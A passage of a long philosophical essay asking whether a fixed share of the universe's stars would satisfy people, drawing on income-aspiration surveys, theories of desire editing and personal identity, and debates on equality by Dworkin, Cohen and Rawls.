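Stutzer (2003) found a lower figure in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*. He used 4,554 complete interviews with Swiss residents from 1992 to 1994. On average, households earned 5,653 francs a month and said 4,422 would be enough. After adjusting for family size, age, education and other differences, households with 10% more income put the amount that would be enough 4.2% higher. In a second Swiss survey, which followed people from one year to the next, those with 10% more income in 1999 said in 2000 that they needed 4.5% more to make ends meet.

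Suppose a household earns 100 and says that it needs 200. Let need grow in proportion to income raised to the power *b*. With *b* at 0.42, every 10% rise in income raises stated need by about 4%. After the first rise, the household earns 110 and needs about 208. After the thirteenth it earns 345 and needs 336, so the gap has closed. In general, if need starts at *R* times income, the gap closes when income has grown by a factor of

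*R*^(1/(1 − *b*)).

| Rise in need for each 10% rise in income | *b* | Income at which the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Stutzer) | 0.42 | 330 |
| 6% (Leyden) | 0.6 | 566 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 102,400 |
| 10% | 1 | never |

Under either published estimate, people's income eventually catches up with their needs, though they have to earn much more than they first thought. Income would always fall short only if needs rose at least as fast as income did.

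The same power determines whether need would keep growing over a very long life. Suppose an owner spends each year what would have seemed sufficient the year before. If *b* is less than 1, spending settles at a fixed level, because each adjustment is a fraction of the last. At Stutzer's averages that level is about 3,700 francs a month. A household that started on ten times the average income would spend 56,500 francs a month in the first year, 11,500 in the second and 5,900 in the third, and would keep falling toward that level. If *b* is 1 and the owner always wants 1% more than last year, spending grows by 1% a year and uses up any share within thousands of years. The Swiss and Leyden estimates of *b* are below 1, so by those estimates people's wants would level off, at least at ordinary incomes.

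These estimates have weaknesses. People who understate their income may also understate their needs, which would make the two appear linked even if they weren't. Stutzer thinks the second survey makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. "Sufficient" is also a low standard, since the average household already earned more than it said it needed and presumably enjoyed the extra income.

The most serious problem is that the share lies far outside the range of incomes studied. Stutzer's highest income category began at 18,000 francs a month, about three times the average, while half a billion stars put out about 106 doublings (32 orders of magnitude) more power than one person uses now. A pattern found among Swiss households is not a reliable guide over that range. If the Leyden figure did hold throughout, stated need would grow by about 64 doublings, and the share would still supply several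 trillion times what its owner said was sufficient.

Stutzer's figures for happiness can't hold over 106 doublings of income. Doubling a household's income was associated with an extra 0.185 points of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, and the average was already 8.24, so fewer than ten doublings would take the average person to the top of the scale. Either satisfaction levels off or people change what they mean by ten, and the survey data can't show which.

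Stutzer's data also suggest why higher incomes disappoint people. Doubling a household's income went with 0.185 extra points. It would have gone with about 0.30 if stated need had stayed the same, so rising needs cancelled more than a third of the gain. Once he accounted for the gap between income and need, income alone had no detectable effect.

Need also rises more easily than it falls. Among people with the same current income, those who had once been much better off said they needed about 13% more than those whose finances had not changed. Those who had once been much worse off said they needed about 4% less, a difference that could be due to chance. This could hurt an owner who spends heavily in the first few thousand years and then has to live on what remains.

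### New things to buy

All of these studies measure what people want from the goods that exist when they answer. The economist Philip Trammell argues that this matters a great deal for predictions about the long run. In a talk called *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists could study how well-being rises with consumption, as economists do today, but they would learn only how much people gain from more horses, not how much they would gain from antibiotics or recorded music.

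In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell says that economists' models typically understate the benefits of growth because they do not distinguish new products from more of the old ones. The value of extra consumption can fall quickly at any one time, but extra consumption can still be worth a lot later, when there are new things to consume. He says this helps explain why people save so much. People who would gain little from more of today's goods have reason to save if they expect better goods in future.

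A small calculation shows how new products can remove a ceiling. Suppose that the value of each product follows the bounded curve, so that no amount of it is worth more than 1. If a person divides *r* units of resources equally among *n* such products, and the values add up, the total is

*u* = *n* × *r*/(*r* + *n* × *k*).

With *k* equal to one unit, the totals are as follows.

| Resources (*r*) | 1 product | 1,000 products | 1,000,000 products |
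|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 500 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 999 | 500,000 |

With one product, the person is almost satisfied at a thousand units of resources. With a million products, the value rises almost in proportion to resources until the person has hundreds of thousands of units. If the number of products had no limit, the total value would be *r*/*k*, and a fixed share would supply a tiny fraction of the value that the whole universe could. So even if each desire is easy to satisfy, it can be impossible to satisfy a person whose list of desires keeps growing.

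This example depends on assumptions that favour Trammell's side. The products are assumed to be equally good and to add value separately, but a new product often replaces an old one. Many new products also need fewer resources than the ones they replace, as when a phone replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of records. Yudkowsky's puzzles and Bostrom's tea also need very little. The worry applies to products that need a lot of matter or energy, and nobody knows whether inventors will keep finding good products of that kind.

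Time also limits how many products a person can use. Spending an hour on each of a million products would take 114 years around the clock, so an ordinary human could never reach the right-hand column of the table, however rich. Someone who lives for eons, or who thinks a thousand times faster, could. People with eighty years may stop wanting more things when they run out of time to use them, which is one reason to doubt that people who give modest answers today would still give them after enhancement.

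### Wanting more than other people

Some desires depend on what others have. The clearest evidence in Stutzer's study comes from a comparison of 490 Swiss communities. Households with the same income said they needed 1.9% more where average income was 10% higher. Prices are also higher in richer places, which could explain the difference without any rivalry, so Stutzer compared people who had contact with their neighbours with people who didn't. For the same 10% difference in average income, those with contact said they needed 2.3% more and those without said 1.2% more. Prices don't easily explain the gap of 1.1 percentage points, although it falls just short of statistical significance.

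If a household alone earns 10% more, its stated need rises by about 4%. If everyone in the community earns 10% more, its stated need rises by 5.9%, about 4% because of its own income and nearly 2% because of its neighbours'. If its neighbours' incomes rise at the same rate as its own, the household in the earlier example that needed 200 would have to earn about 547, instead of 330, for its income to match its stated need. A settlement that made everybody rich at once would raise everyone's stated need in this way.

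Need still rises more slowly than income in this calculation, so everyone could catch up. That would not be true if people cared only about their rank. Rablen's *Relativity, Rank, and the Utility of Income* (2007) mathematically models people who care only about rank and get used to their position over time. Their satisfaction at different incomes follows the curve that the Leyden researchers had used. The model shows that answers about what income is sufficient could come from people who care only about position, though it is not evidence that people really are like this. Stutzer also cites an older study by van de Stadt, Kapteyn and van de Geer, which followed people over two surveys. They could rule out the idea that satisfaction depends only on absolute income, but could not tell whether it depends entirely or only partly on relative income.

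Bostrom's two yacht owners cannot both come first, and the same problem arises in larger groups. If all 8.3 billion people alive today want to be among the richest 1%, only 83 million can succeed. Giving everyone a thousand times as much would leave the same 83 million at the top. A growing share would not help either, because two rivals who each receive more whenever they want more will stay level.

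Equal shares would satisfy the desire not to be poorer than one's neighbours, but not the desire to be richer than them. If most people's concern about relative wealth is a dislike of falling behind, a fixed share would satisfy them more fully when everyone's share is equal.

This equality would last only until people began to use their shares. After a million years, those who had used little would hold more than those who had moved stars around, and some would have given their shares away or lost them in bets. Rivals might also compete over how much they use instead of how much they own. Suppose two neighbours start at two kilowatts each, and each tries to use 1% more than the other did the year before. Both then increase their use by 1% a year, and neither gets ahead for long. At the original rate, half a billion stars would have lasted either of them about 10^42 years. With this growth,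 they would last about 9,250 years.

People could avoid such a race by choosing whom they compare themselves with. Stutzer notes that people partly choose these reference groups, which may even include families in television soap operas. A world with billions of contests that each used few resources would have billions of winners. But someone might care only about a contest in which he comes second, and more resources would not help him.

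### From these people to enhanced minds

The surveys cover people with ordinary brains who expect to live less than a century. They are a reasonable starting point, because a settlement would need the consent of such people, but they do not test what the same people would want later. One of Bain's results shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about long lives from short ones. More young people than old people chose the $100 billion prize, although age made less difference in poorer countries. In Stutzer's data, stated need peaks at around age 48, and retired people say they need about 6% less than employed people.

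Older people may want less because experience has taught them that money adds less than they once expected. If so, people who live for eons will learn this too and want less over time. Or older people may want less because they have fewer years left to spend money. In that case, people who never age would go on wanting what the young want, or more. A third possibility is that people born earlier grew up with less and never came to expect more. A survey that asks people of different ages the same question at a single time cannot separate these explanations, and the first two imply opposite answers about whether a fixed share would be enough.

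Growing up is the closest thing to enhancement that people have experienced. Few six-year-olds asked to describe an ideal life would include a house, a university education or a year of travel, and many would be happy with a dog and an endless supply of sweets. A trustee who gave them exactly that for life would be following their sincere wishes. Adults usually cost far more to satisfy than children, mostly because they want things that a child cannot yet understand, but the amount is still limited. Someone deciding today how much to accept on behalf of a mind a million times larger may be in a similar position to the child.

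## Editing one's own desires, and whose desires count

A child cannot decide what they will want as an adult, but a person whose mind runs on a computer might be able to choose their future desires by changing the code. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, uses a program called an exoself to give him a new, all-consuming passion at random intervals. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he read all the higher mathematics in the library and added several results to group theory. Earlier still, he wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the human brain.

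Peer would be an almost ideal owner of a fixed share. If he carves simulated wood, takes an hour over each leg and runs his mind on 20 watts, one star would supply enough energy for about 1.7 × 10^39 legs. The exoself might one day give him a passion for moving stars, but he could leave that off the list of passions it can choose from.

### Whether Peer is missing anything

Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty* and calls it utterly horrifying. He argues that if Peer can make himself love carving table legs, he might as well make himself love tic-tac-toe, or lie motionless on a pillow in permanent ecstasy. Yudkowsky considers none of these a worthy use of a human-level mind. Peer also learns nothing from the last table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

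Some of his readers defended Peer. One asked for a little respect for the pleasure of doing things that have no educational value. Another saw nothing abhorrent in altering one's own brain and was more horrified by the thought of spending eternity on theorems that make life no easier. A third pointed out that Peer took up table legs because the exoself happened to pick them, not because he had used up everything harder.

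Peer himself has no complaint. His life lacks nothing if, as Barrett's theory holds, a person's good consists in getting what they desire, but it lacks a great deal if the use of one's abilities also counts. The owner of a fixed share need not settle which theory is right, because Peer would not ask for more resources in either case.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the motionless blob is harder to dismiss. If the only test of a desire is how easily its owner can satisfy it, the best desire is for something the owner already has. A mind could edit itself to want only that its star contain the exact number of atoms it already contains. Hardly anyone would accept that edit, though it would leave them fully satisfied. People who would choose desires that are easy to satisfy must therefore care about something besides ease.

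### Choosing to want less

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that people would anyway choose desires that are easy to satisfy. NIMBYs ("not in my back yard") are residents who oppose new building near their homes, and people alive today might similarly want to keep the universe uncrowded. If enough of them insisted on a private planet, for example, creating a very large population would mean overriding their wishes. But according to the essay, this conflict would probably be mild if minds become digital. Digital people could reshape their desires directly, and would probably avoid tastes that are hard to satisfy, since those lead to disappointment. They might prefer to do abstract mathematics and write poetry with their friends. They would probably also drop the kind of envy that makes someone unhappy because a neighbour has a better car.

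The claim is only that, all else equal, people would prefer desires that are easier to satisfy. A small edit to their desires would plausibly be enough, since the desire most likely to make them outgrow a fixed share is the desire for steady growth.

The edit has to come early, though. A person who starts at 20 watts and doubles their power use every century uses up half a billion stars in about 13,900 years. If they stop wanting growth 5,000 years before the stars would run out, they can keep using as much power as 30 Suns for another 10^17 years or so. If they wait until a century before, half the share is left, but it lasts only 144 years at the rate of use they have reached.

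People who edit their desires to avoid disappointment may therefore do it too late. When the edit would save nearly all of their share, they have used only about one part in 10^15 of it and have no reason to feel poor, so they would have to act on a calculation alone. People are not very good at this when saving for retirement, but an enhanced person might be better.

Some desires would use up less of the total resources than they seem to, even if nobody edited them. A reader of the essay suggests that people who want high status may go on competing for the same things as today, such as land in interesting places on Earth. They might trade enormous amounts of computing power for that land, but the seller could then use the computing power for something else, so the competition itself consumes little.

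### Reasons to keep an ambition

The man who wants to rearrange a cluster of stars into a sculpture would not get what he wants from a contented life without it. If he deleted the desire, he would stop minding that the sculpture didn't exist, but judged by what he wants now, he would have failed. Similarly, almost no parents of a dying child would stop loving the child to escape grief, even if they could.

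*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008) distinguishes interests that give a person reason not to change in ways that would remove them from interests that give no such reason. Bostrom observes that a person's interest in sleep is no reason to avoid becoming someone who needs no sleep. He calls interests that do give such a reason categorical, the word Williams used for desires that give a reason to go on living. Bostrom's example is Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to respect his wife's central wishes. She does not want him to become posthuman, which Bostrom defines as having health, intellect or emotional capacity that greatly exceeds what any human can now reach. Changing might give Mr Bloggs a longer life and a better understanding of the world, and still be bad for him overall.

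The same reasoning protects an ambition from deletion only if its owner endorses it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and cannot see why anyone enjoys frivolity, but who would like to value seriousness a little less. People in his position would probably welcome an edit. Many people who envy their neighbours wish they didn't, so they might often edit out their envy too.

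So editing would remove the desires people would rather not have and leave the ones they are proud of. Some of the desires that use the most resources could easily be among the latter. The founder who wants descendants as numerous as the stars does not see this as a weakness. People already take drugs that make them want less food or fewer cigarettes, but we can infer little from this about whether they would take one that removed their life's ambition, because no such drug has been available.

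### The few who keep growing

Even if nearly everyone chose to be content, the total demand for resources might hardly fall. Suppose that all but one person in a million edit themselves to be happy on 20 watts forever, and that the other 8,300 people double their power use every century. After 2,000 years, those 8,300 use as much power as everybody else combined. If the stock of energy were their only limit, they would use up all the reachable stars in about 16,550 years. If all 8.3 billion people had doubled their use every century, the stars would have lasted about 14,550 years, which is 2,000 years less.

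*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* makes a similar point about population. If even a small group has consistently higher birth rates, or is keener to expand, its members will eventually make up a large share of the population. The essay considers this partly good because it favors a large future. But it also warns of a race in which the most ruthless expanders win and nothing beautiful or valuable survives, and it suggests that everyone might have to coordinate their expansion to prevent this.

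Contentment would also have to be stable. Suppose each contented person has a one in a million chance per century of developing a permanent desire for growth. About 8,300 people would develop it in the first century, and 63% of people would have it after 100 million years. Someone could guard against this by making their desires impossible to change, but they would then lose the variety that makes Peer's life more appealing than it first sounds.

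These figures are a problem mainly for a promise to let shares grow. If shares are fixed, the 8,300 can use up only what they own and what others sell or give them. Contented people might sell cheaply, since they have little use for half a billion stars. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to expand as someone who wants a dynasty, and their demand for stars would look the same, so the figures don't show that selfish desires are hard to satisfy.

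### Choosing for a self one has not met

People can roughly predict the result of editing out one desire, but not of enlarging their minds a millionfold. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of the second kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which she summarised in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019). Her main example is an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it. A friend who accepted says he was unsure at first because drinking blood seemed gross, but that one has to become a vampire to understand the value of being one.

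Paul thinks such an experience changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what the experience is like, which they could not learn any other way. It also changes some of their core preferences, so the person who judges the result has different standards from the one who made the choice. Paul's real-life examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a first child. People cannot decide about parenthood by imagining what it would be like for them and comparing that with their present life, because they can only learn what it would be like by becoming parents.

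According to a review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul's own solution is for the person to ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like, pleasant or not. That may be a good way to decide whether to enhance their mind, but it doesn't help them estimate how many stars the new mind will need. If anything, a person who enhances out of curiosity has a reason to hold a lot in reserve, because they might discover a desire that takes many resources to satisfy.

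Asking people who have already changed would be of limited help. The vampires are happy, but Paul notes that Dracula's bite may have twisted what they want. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. One proposed test is whether people approve of the nudge afterwards. The test fails when the nudge changes the values they use to judge it, because they may approve only as a result of that change.

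The same flaw would affect any settlement judged by whether the owners were satisfied. An authority with access to their minds could satisfy everyone with a single star by editing them to want no more. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* warns that a regime might give its digital subjects preferences that keep it in power. Peer's contentment is less troubling because he set up the exoself himself, so the approval that counts is the one he gave before the edit.

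### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew began his book after struggling for years over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His proposal is that a person should decide as if they were a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. For facts about the world, they use the beliefs they have now. For values, they take a weighted average,

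*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … ,

where each *u* is how much one self values the outcome and the weights add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. Choosing conservation won't change her values. She expects that joining the police would lead her to absorb the values of the job, and that her later self would rate that life at 18. If she gives weight *w* to that later self and the rest to her earlier selves, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than conservation's 6 when *w* is above one quarter.

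Editing out an ambition has the same structure. Suppose a person now values a contented life without the ambition at 2 and a life of pursuing it at 6, but after the edit would value the contented life at 18. They should delete the ambition if their later self deserves more than a quarter of the weight, and otherwise keep it.

For someone who will live a million years, this depends heavily on how much weight each century gets. If every century counts equally, the present one gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, and what the person wants now barely matters. If each century instead counts for a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, the present gets 1 − *d* of the weight and all later selves together get *d*. In that case, the person should refuse the edit only if they care about themselves a century from now less than a quarter as much as they do today, which is a very steep discount.

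Pettigrew gives a reason why the discount might be steep in this case. He thinks a person may give less weight to selves who share fewer of their memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are far from their own. Losing the ambition moves a future self's values away from the person's current ones all at once, even if only a day has passed.

This rule also stops people from giving a later self more influence just by making its desires stronger. If a later self's values had a constant weight, someone who could edit their feelings could make that self value contentment at 18 million instead of 18, which would outweigh almost any objection. Pettigrew discusses the problem using the example of Fernando, who can sign up now for a scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando expects to become less generous, and to wish when he retires that he could leave the money to his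 children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and that he shouldn't give way merely because his later self would feel more strongly. As the later self's values become more extreme, they move further from Fernando's current values and get less weight.

A fixed share could do for its owner what the pension scheme does for Fernando. Someone who now thinks most of the universe should go to other minds, and who fears that enhancement would make them greedier, might accept a fixed share because it cannot grow.

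Later regret is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it appears. Pettigrew imagines choosing between two novels, one about a pair of friends and one about a large group. Whichever he reads, he will end up preferring to have read the one about the group, but that novel would depress him and the one about the pair would leave him happy. Under his method, he should choose the pair, because the method compares how well each later self would be doing in the life they actually had. So an enhanced owner might sincerely wish for a growing share and still be doing better, by their own standards, than the person they would have become with one.

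The method needs a common scale for the values of different selves, which some philosophers deny is possible even within one life. Putting a human and a mind a million times larger on one scale is harder still. Pettigrew's sums help show what people disagree about when one says "you'll thank me later" and the other says "but I don't want that", but a planner can't use them to determine how large a share should be.

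### Choosing by present desires

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that later values can have this kind of authority. He finds it plausible that people can only act on their present desires and values. He does not believe that any values bind everyone regardless of what they want, and he sees no reason why expected future values should bind anyone either.

He doesn't think this commits people to staying as they are, because their current values usually include some openness to change. Children generally want to grow up, although they sense that adults care about different things. People train as doctors or take up classical music knowing that it will change their tastes. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that anyone who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to remain much as they are. If Agar is right, and if people did understand it, few would outgrow a fixed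 share. Blackford replies that people can value their current values without wanting them never to change.

Blackford and Pettigrew may largely agree in practice. Most people already care about what will happen to them later, so acting on their present desires gives their later selves some weight. They disagree about someone who does not care at all. Pettigrew can question how little weight that person gives their later selves, while on Blackford's view there may be no further argument to offer them.

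A bigger difficulty for both is that present desires can be hard to determine. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% later said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspects that people asked how long they want to live picture the poor health of old age, and that most would take a pill that reliably prevented it. If the share who favor living to 100 can more than double within one questionnaire, asking people how many stars they want will not give a reliable number for the next billion years.

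Blackford recommends going slowly, with moderate enhancement first and pauses to take stock. Someone who wants to become a doctor can watch doctors, and he borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's word "aspiration" for that kind of change. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so choosing it is closer to what she calls an adventure. He adds that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes in values that we are now glad of, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos. People who set fixed shares before anyone has been enhanced would be in the ancestors' position, and they could follow his advice only by delaying the settlement or leaving part of it open.

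### Whether a changed mind keeps the claim

Suppose someone accepts a share today, and in a million years a mind with very different desires asks to use it or asks for a better deal. That mind may not be the same person. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) holds that personal identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, which come in degrees. He concludes that weaker connections can reduce both what a person deserves for past actions and how far past commitments bind them.

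A person's connections to their earlier self could become very weak even if they never changed abruptly. If they keep 99% of their memories and desires from each century to the next, half of the original ones are gone after about 6,900 years, and 0.004% remain after 100,000 years.

In an example of Parfit's, retold by Pettigrew, a young Russian socialist called Pyotr will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who work it. Because he fears that age will make him conservative, he also makes his wife Anna promise never to let him cancel it. Years later he asks her to let him cancel it, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, but Parfit thinks Pyotr cannot because, in an ethically important sense, he is no longer the man to whom Anna made the promise.

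An enhanced mind that wants to reopen a settlement cannot easily argue that the human who agreed to it was effectively someone else, because the mind holds its stars only because that human received them. If the connection between them is too weak for the agreement to bind the mind, it seems too weak for the mind to inherit the property. The mind could still ask for help because it exists and has needs, as a stranger or a descendant might, but that would be a new claim.

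Bostrom thinks a person's connection to their earlier self can survive much larger changes than people expect. If Joe Bloggs turned into Joseph Haydn, every memory, goal and skill that made Bloggs who he was would disappear, but a person who becomes posthuman could keep all of these. Bostrom thinks the case is strongest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and comes through free choices at each step. It also helps if the person can still use their old abilities from time to time, keeps their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships, and if the change makes sense as part of their life story.

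Bostrom doesn't require all of this, since we do not demand it of people who emigrate or convert to another religion. His main argument is that adults have far greater mental abilities than the infants they once were and remember almost nothing of infancy. If a standard of identity is so strict that a posthuman doesn't count as the original person, an adult probably doesn't count as the original child either, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. Bostrom makes the same reply to Walter Glannon, who argued that a person could not remain the same over 200 years because memories and plans would not stretch that far, and adds that he can easily think of projects that would take him many hundreds of years.

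The comparison works well for property. A woman of eighty still owns the house she inherited at two, and no court would ask how much she remembers. By that standard, an owner who grew gradually into a vast mind would keep their stars. Bostrom's conditions count more heavily against the supposedly safer choice of editing oneself to want less, because suddenly removing a person's main ambitions removes the basic desires he would like them to keep.

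The size of a fixed share does not depend on who owns it, so a mistake about identity would put the wrong mind in charge without using any more stars. Copying, however, can increase the number of owners. Suppose an owner makes an exact copy of themselves. Both minds have the same memories and the same connection to the person who signed, so neither has a better claim. With a fixed share, they would have to divide it. If every mind that continued the original person were entitled to a full share, the total would double each time all of those minds copied themselves. If they did so every century, they would have more than a thousand shares after a thousand years.

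## Fixed shares or shares that grow with desire

The terms of the settlement decide whose resources go to meet new claims, such as those of an owner who keeps making copies of themselves. Four designs cover most of the options. Everyone could get an equal fixed share and nothing more. Everyone could get a share that grows with their desires, drawn from a common fund. Shares could be fixed at the start, with owners free to save them, sell them and buy other people's. Or most of the fund could be handed out as fixed shares while a trustee keeps a limited reserve for later claims.

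### The designs on one example

Suppose again that the 8.3 billion people now alive divide one percent of about 4 billion galaxies. Together they hold 4 × 10^18 stars, or about 480 million per person. Everyone starts by using one star. One person in a million, or 8,300 people, then doubles their claim every century, and nobody else ever wants a second star.

With growing shares, the 8,300 claim 8,300 × 2^*n* stars after *n* centuries. That reaches 4 × 10^18 when *n* is 48.8, so the fund runs out after about 4,900 years. If the other 99% of the galaxies are also used to keep the promise, they last only another 660 years, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings.

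Here too, the number of people whose desires grow makes little difference. The fund would last about 2,900 years if all 8.3 billion people kept doubling their claims, and 6,200 if only one person did. Growing shares would therefore be unsustainable even if hardly anyone were greedy.

Travel time would greatly slow the actual collection of stars. After about 2,500 years, the 8,300 would have claims to more stars than the Milky Way contains, but the fastest ship would have covered only 2,500 light-years of a galaxy roughly 100,000 light-years across. Even handing out the first 8.3 billion stars would take thousands of years, and nearly all of the fund lies in other galaxies, millions or billions of light-years away. The promises would exceed the fund after 4,900 years, when most of its stars would still be untouched. Claimants would have to queue, and someone would have to decide who goes first,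 which is the kind of rationing that growing shares were meant to avoid.

The fund could support slowly growing claims. If each person's claim rose by one star a century, the fund would last 48 billion years. By then each person would have received 480 million stars, so this is a fixed share given out in instalments.

The table compares the designs. In the third row, the growers buy nine tenths of everyone else's stars. In the fourth, a trustee keeps a tenth of the fund and gives any claimant at most one extra share.

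| Design | Year when a grower's claims go unmet | Stars the grower then has | Stars each other person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed share | 2,880 | 480 million | 480 million |
| Growing share | 4,880 | 480 trillion | 1 |
| Fixed share, tradable | 4,860 | 430 trillion | 48 million, plus whatever the growers paid |
| Fixed share with a reserve | 2,970 | 870 million | 430 million |

Trading does almost as much for the growers as an open promise would, and it leaves the other 99% of the galaxies alone. But the sellers have to agree, and they may want a lot in return. Even if the growers paid with everything they received, a millionth of the fund, each seller would get only about 480 stars in exchange for 430 million. Someone who will never want a second star might accept that, but anyone who suspects their desires might change would be foolish to accept.

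The right to save is itself a kind of insurance, because an owner who uses only one star's resources for a million years and then starts doubling that use can still keep that up for nearly 2,900 years.

A reserve works only if there is a limit on how much each person can claim. If the trustee met every claim in full, the growers would empty a reserve of a tenth of the fund by about year 4,550, only 330 years sooner than they would have emptied the whole fund. With a limit of one extra share each, the same reserve could serve 920 million people.

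### The case against paying for whatever people want

The offer was acceptable because it required few resources. People with other plans for the universe have no reason to agree to an open-ended promise that could let a single person take everything within 7,000 years.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also makes an argument from fairness. *What is Equality* (Dworkin, 1981) imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and enjoy their lives about equally. Jack believes he could solve the riddle of the universe's origin if everything were at his disposal, so his present life seems to him a small fraction of what it could be. Jill thinks the riddle is unsolvable and has no comparable dream. Dworkin sees no reason of equality to take resources from Jill and give them to Jack, because their actual lives are much the same and they differ in their fantasies about lives they might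 have led.

Jack could reply that he will always regret not having more. Dworkin answers that only reasonable regret matters, and that nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers, the lifespan of Methuselah or an unfairly large share. But then we need to know what a fair share is before we can tell which regrets are reasonable. If we define a fair share as the one that leaves everybody with equal regrets, we can't tell whether an extra million dollars would be fair to Jack until we know what he could reasonably regret once he had it. That means comparing it with some further distribution, and so on without end. A share that grows with desire has the same defect, since a trustee can't work out from desires alone when to stop paying.

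Dworkin's test gives less support to fixed shares once enhancement becomes common. He allows that people can reasonably regret lacking the powers and lifespan that most people have. If most people enlarged their minds a thousandfold, someone who lacked the resources to do so would have a complaint by his standard. Equal shares on this scale would prevent that complaint, except from people who had sold or wasted theirs.

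Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as happy as other people. Dworkin thinks Louis would be asking for more than his fair share if he wanted extra money to buy them. The objection, according to course notes in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), is that a share whose size depends only on what its owner wants takes no account of anyone else's interests.

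The American political philosopher John Rawls compared a man who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equalising their satisfaction would mean giving the second man a higher income. Rawls objected that people have some part in forming their own preferences, so others can ask them to live within a fair income. He thought that denying this treats people as passive carriers of desires. His objection applies even more strongly to owners who can edit their minds, because they have more control over what they want.

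A growing share would also encourage people to want more. Someone who claims an extra star from the common fund gives up only about one eight-billionth of a star, and everyone else gives up the rest. Anyone who can edit their desires could therefore give themselves the ambition to found an empire, with resources that would mostly come from others. A trustee who wanted to grant resources only for genuine desires would need to inspect people's minds, and would still find the edited desire genuine.

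Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, gave the extreme case in 1974 when he imagined a utility monster that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He argued that a theory that maximises total utility would require us all to be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". The growing share is open to the same objection, and it is worse in one respect. Nozick's monster enjoys what it consumes, but a person can claim from the fund just by wanting more, even if each extra star gives them almost nothing.

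### Desires nobody chose

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Dworkin in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). He agrees that nobody owes Louis his claret, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Photography is expensive and fishing is cheap, so Fred can afford his hobby and Paul can't. Paul could go fishing, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it. Cohen thinks a society committed to equality should subsidise Paul's photography. He argues that such a society should distinguish what people are responsible for from what is bad luck, rather than preferences from resources, as Dworkin does.

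Cohen also thinks Rawls is inconsistent. Rawls denied that people should earn more for working harder, partly because their natural abilities influence how hard they try. If people who are only partly responsible for their effort get no reward for it, it is odd that people who are only partly responsible for their expensive tastes should bear the whole cost of them.

An enhanced person could resemble Paul. She enlarges her mind for ordinary reasons, such as curiosity or a wish to keep up with her friends, and then finds she cares about something that requires a million stars. Nobody could have told her this beforehand, and it seems harsh to hold her to an agreement made by someone who could not imagine what she now wants.

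But Cohen would not compensate people for bad luck from a gamble they could have avoided, and enhancement may be such a gamble. He suggests we would have less sympathy for a man with an expensive taste in music if a wise teacher had warned him not to cultivate it. Anyone who has read the arguments about growing minds has had a similar warning. The claim to compensation is stronger for people who enhanced themselves before anyone understood the risk, or who could not have kept a job or talked with others without doing so.

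Being able to edit desires weakens the claim further. Cohen holds people responsible for tastes they could now unlearn. On his view, someone who could not have avoided a disadvantage but can now overcome it can ask for help overcoming it, but not for compensation too, unless overcoming it would take more resources than compensating them. Deleting a desire would probably take very little energy, so the fund would owe the woman who wants a million stars only the edit.

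She might not want the edit. Cohen observes, in criticizing Dworkin, that someone with an expensive taste in music usually regrets its price and not the taste itself. Dworkin was willing to treat a craving as a handicap if the person wished to be rid of it. On that view, an addict who hates his addiction has a claim but a music lover who is proud of his taste does not, which seems backwards if neither chose his desire. An edit is hard to call a cure if it would destroy something the person has good reason to value. Under Cohen's rule, a few people would then still have a valid claim, because they could not foresee their desires and could remove them only at a serious loss.

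Cohen proposes that people should have equal access to advantage, so even a valid claim to more resources ends when the claimant is as well placed as everybody else. He also says that equality must compete with other values. His principle can reduce shares too. His example is Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights, and who still needs less money than most people to be equally happy. Cohen would pay for Jude's trip to Spain, but thinks Jude could reasonably accept a somewhat smaller income than others because he gets so much happiness from what he has. By the same reasoning, an owner who could be blissful on 20 watts might get a smaller share.

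### Capacities and tastes

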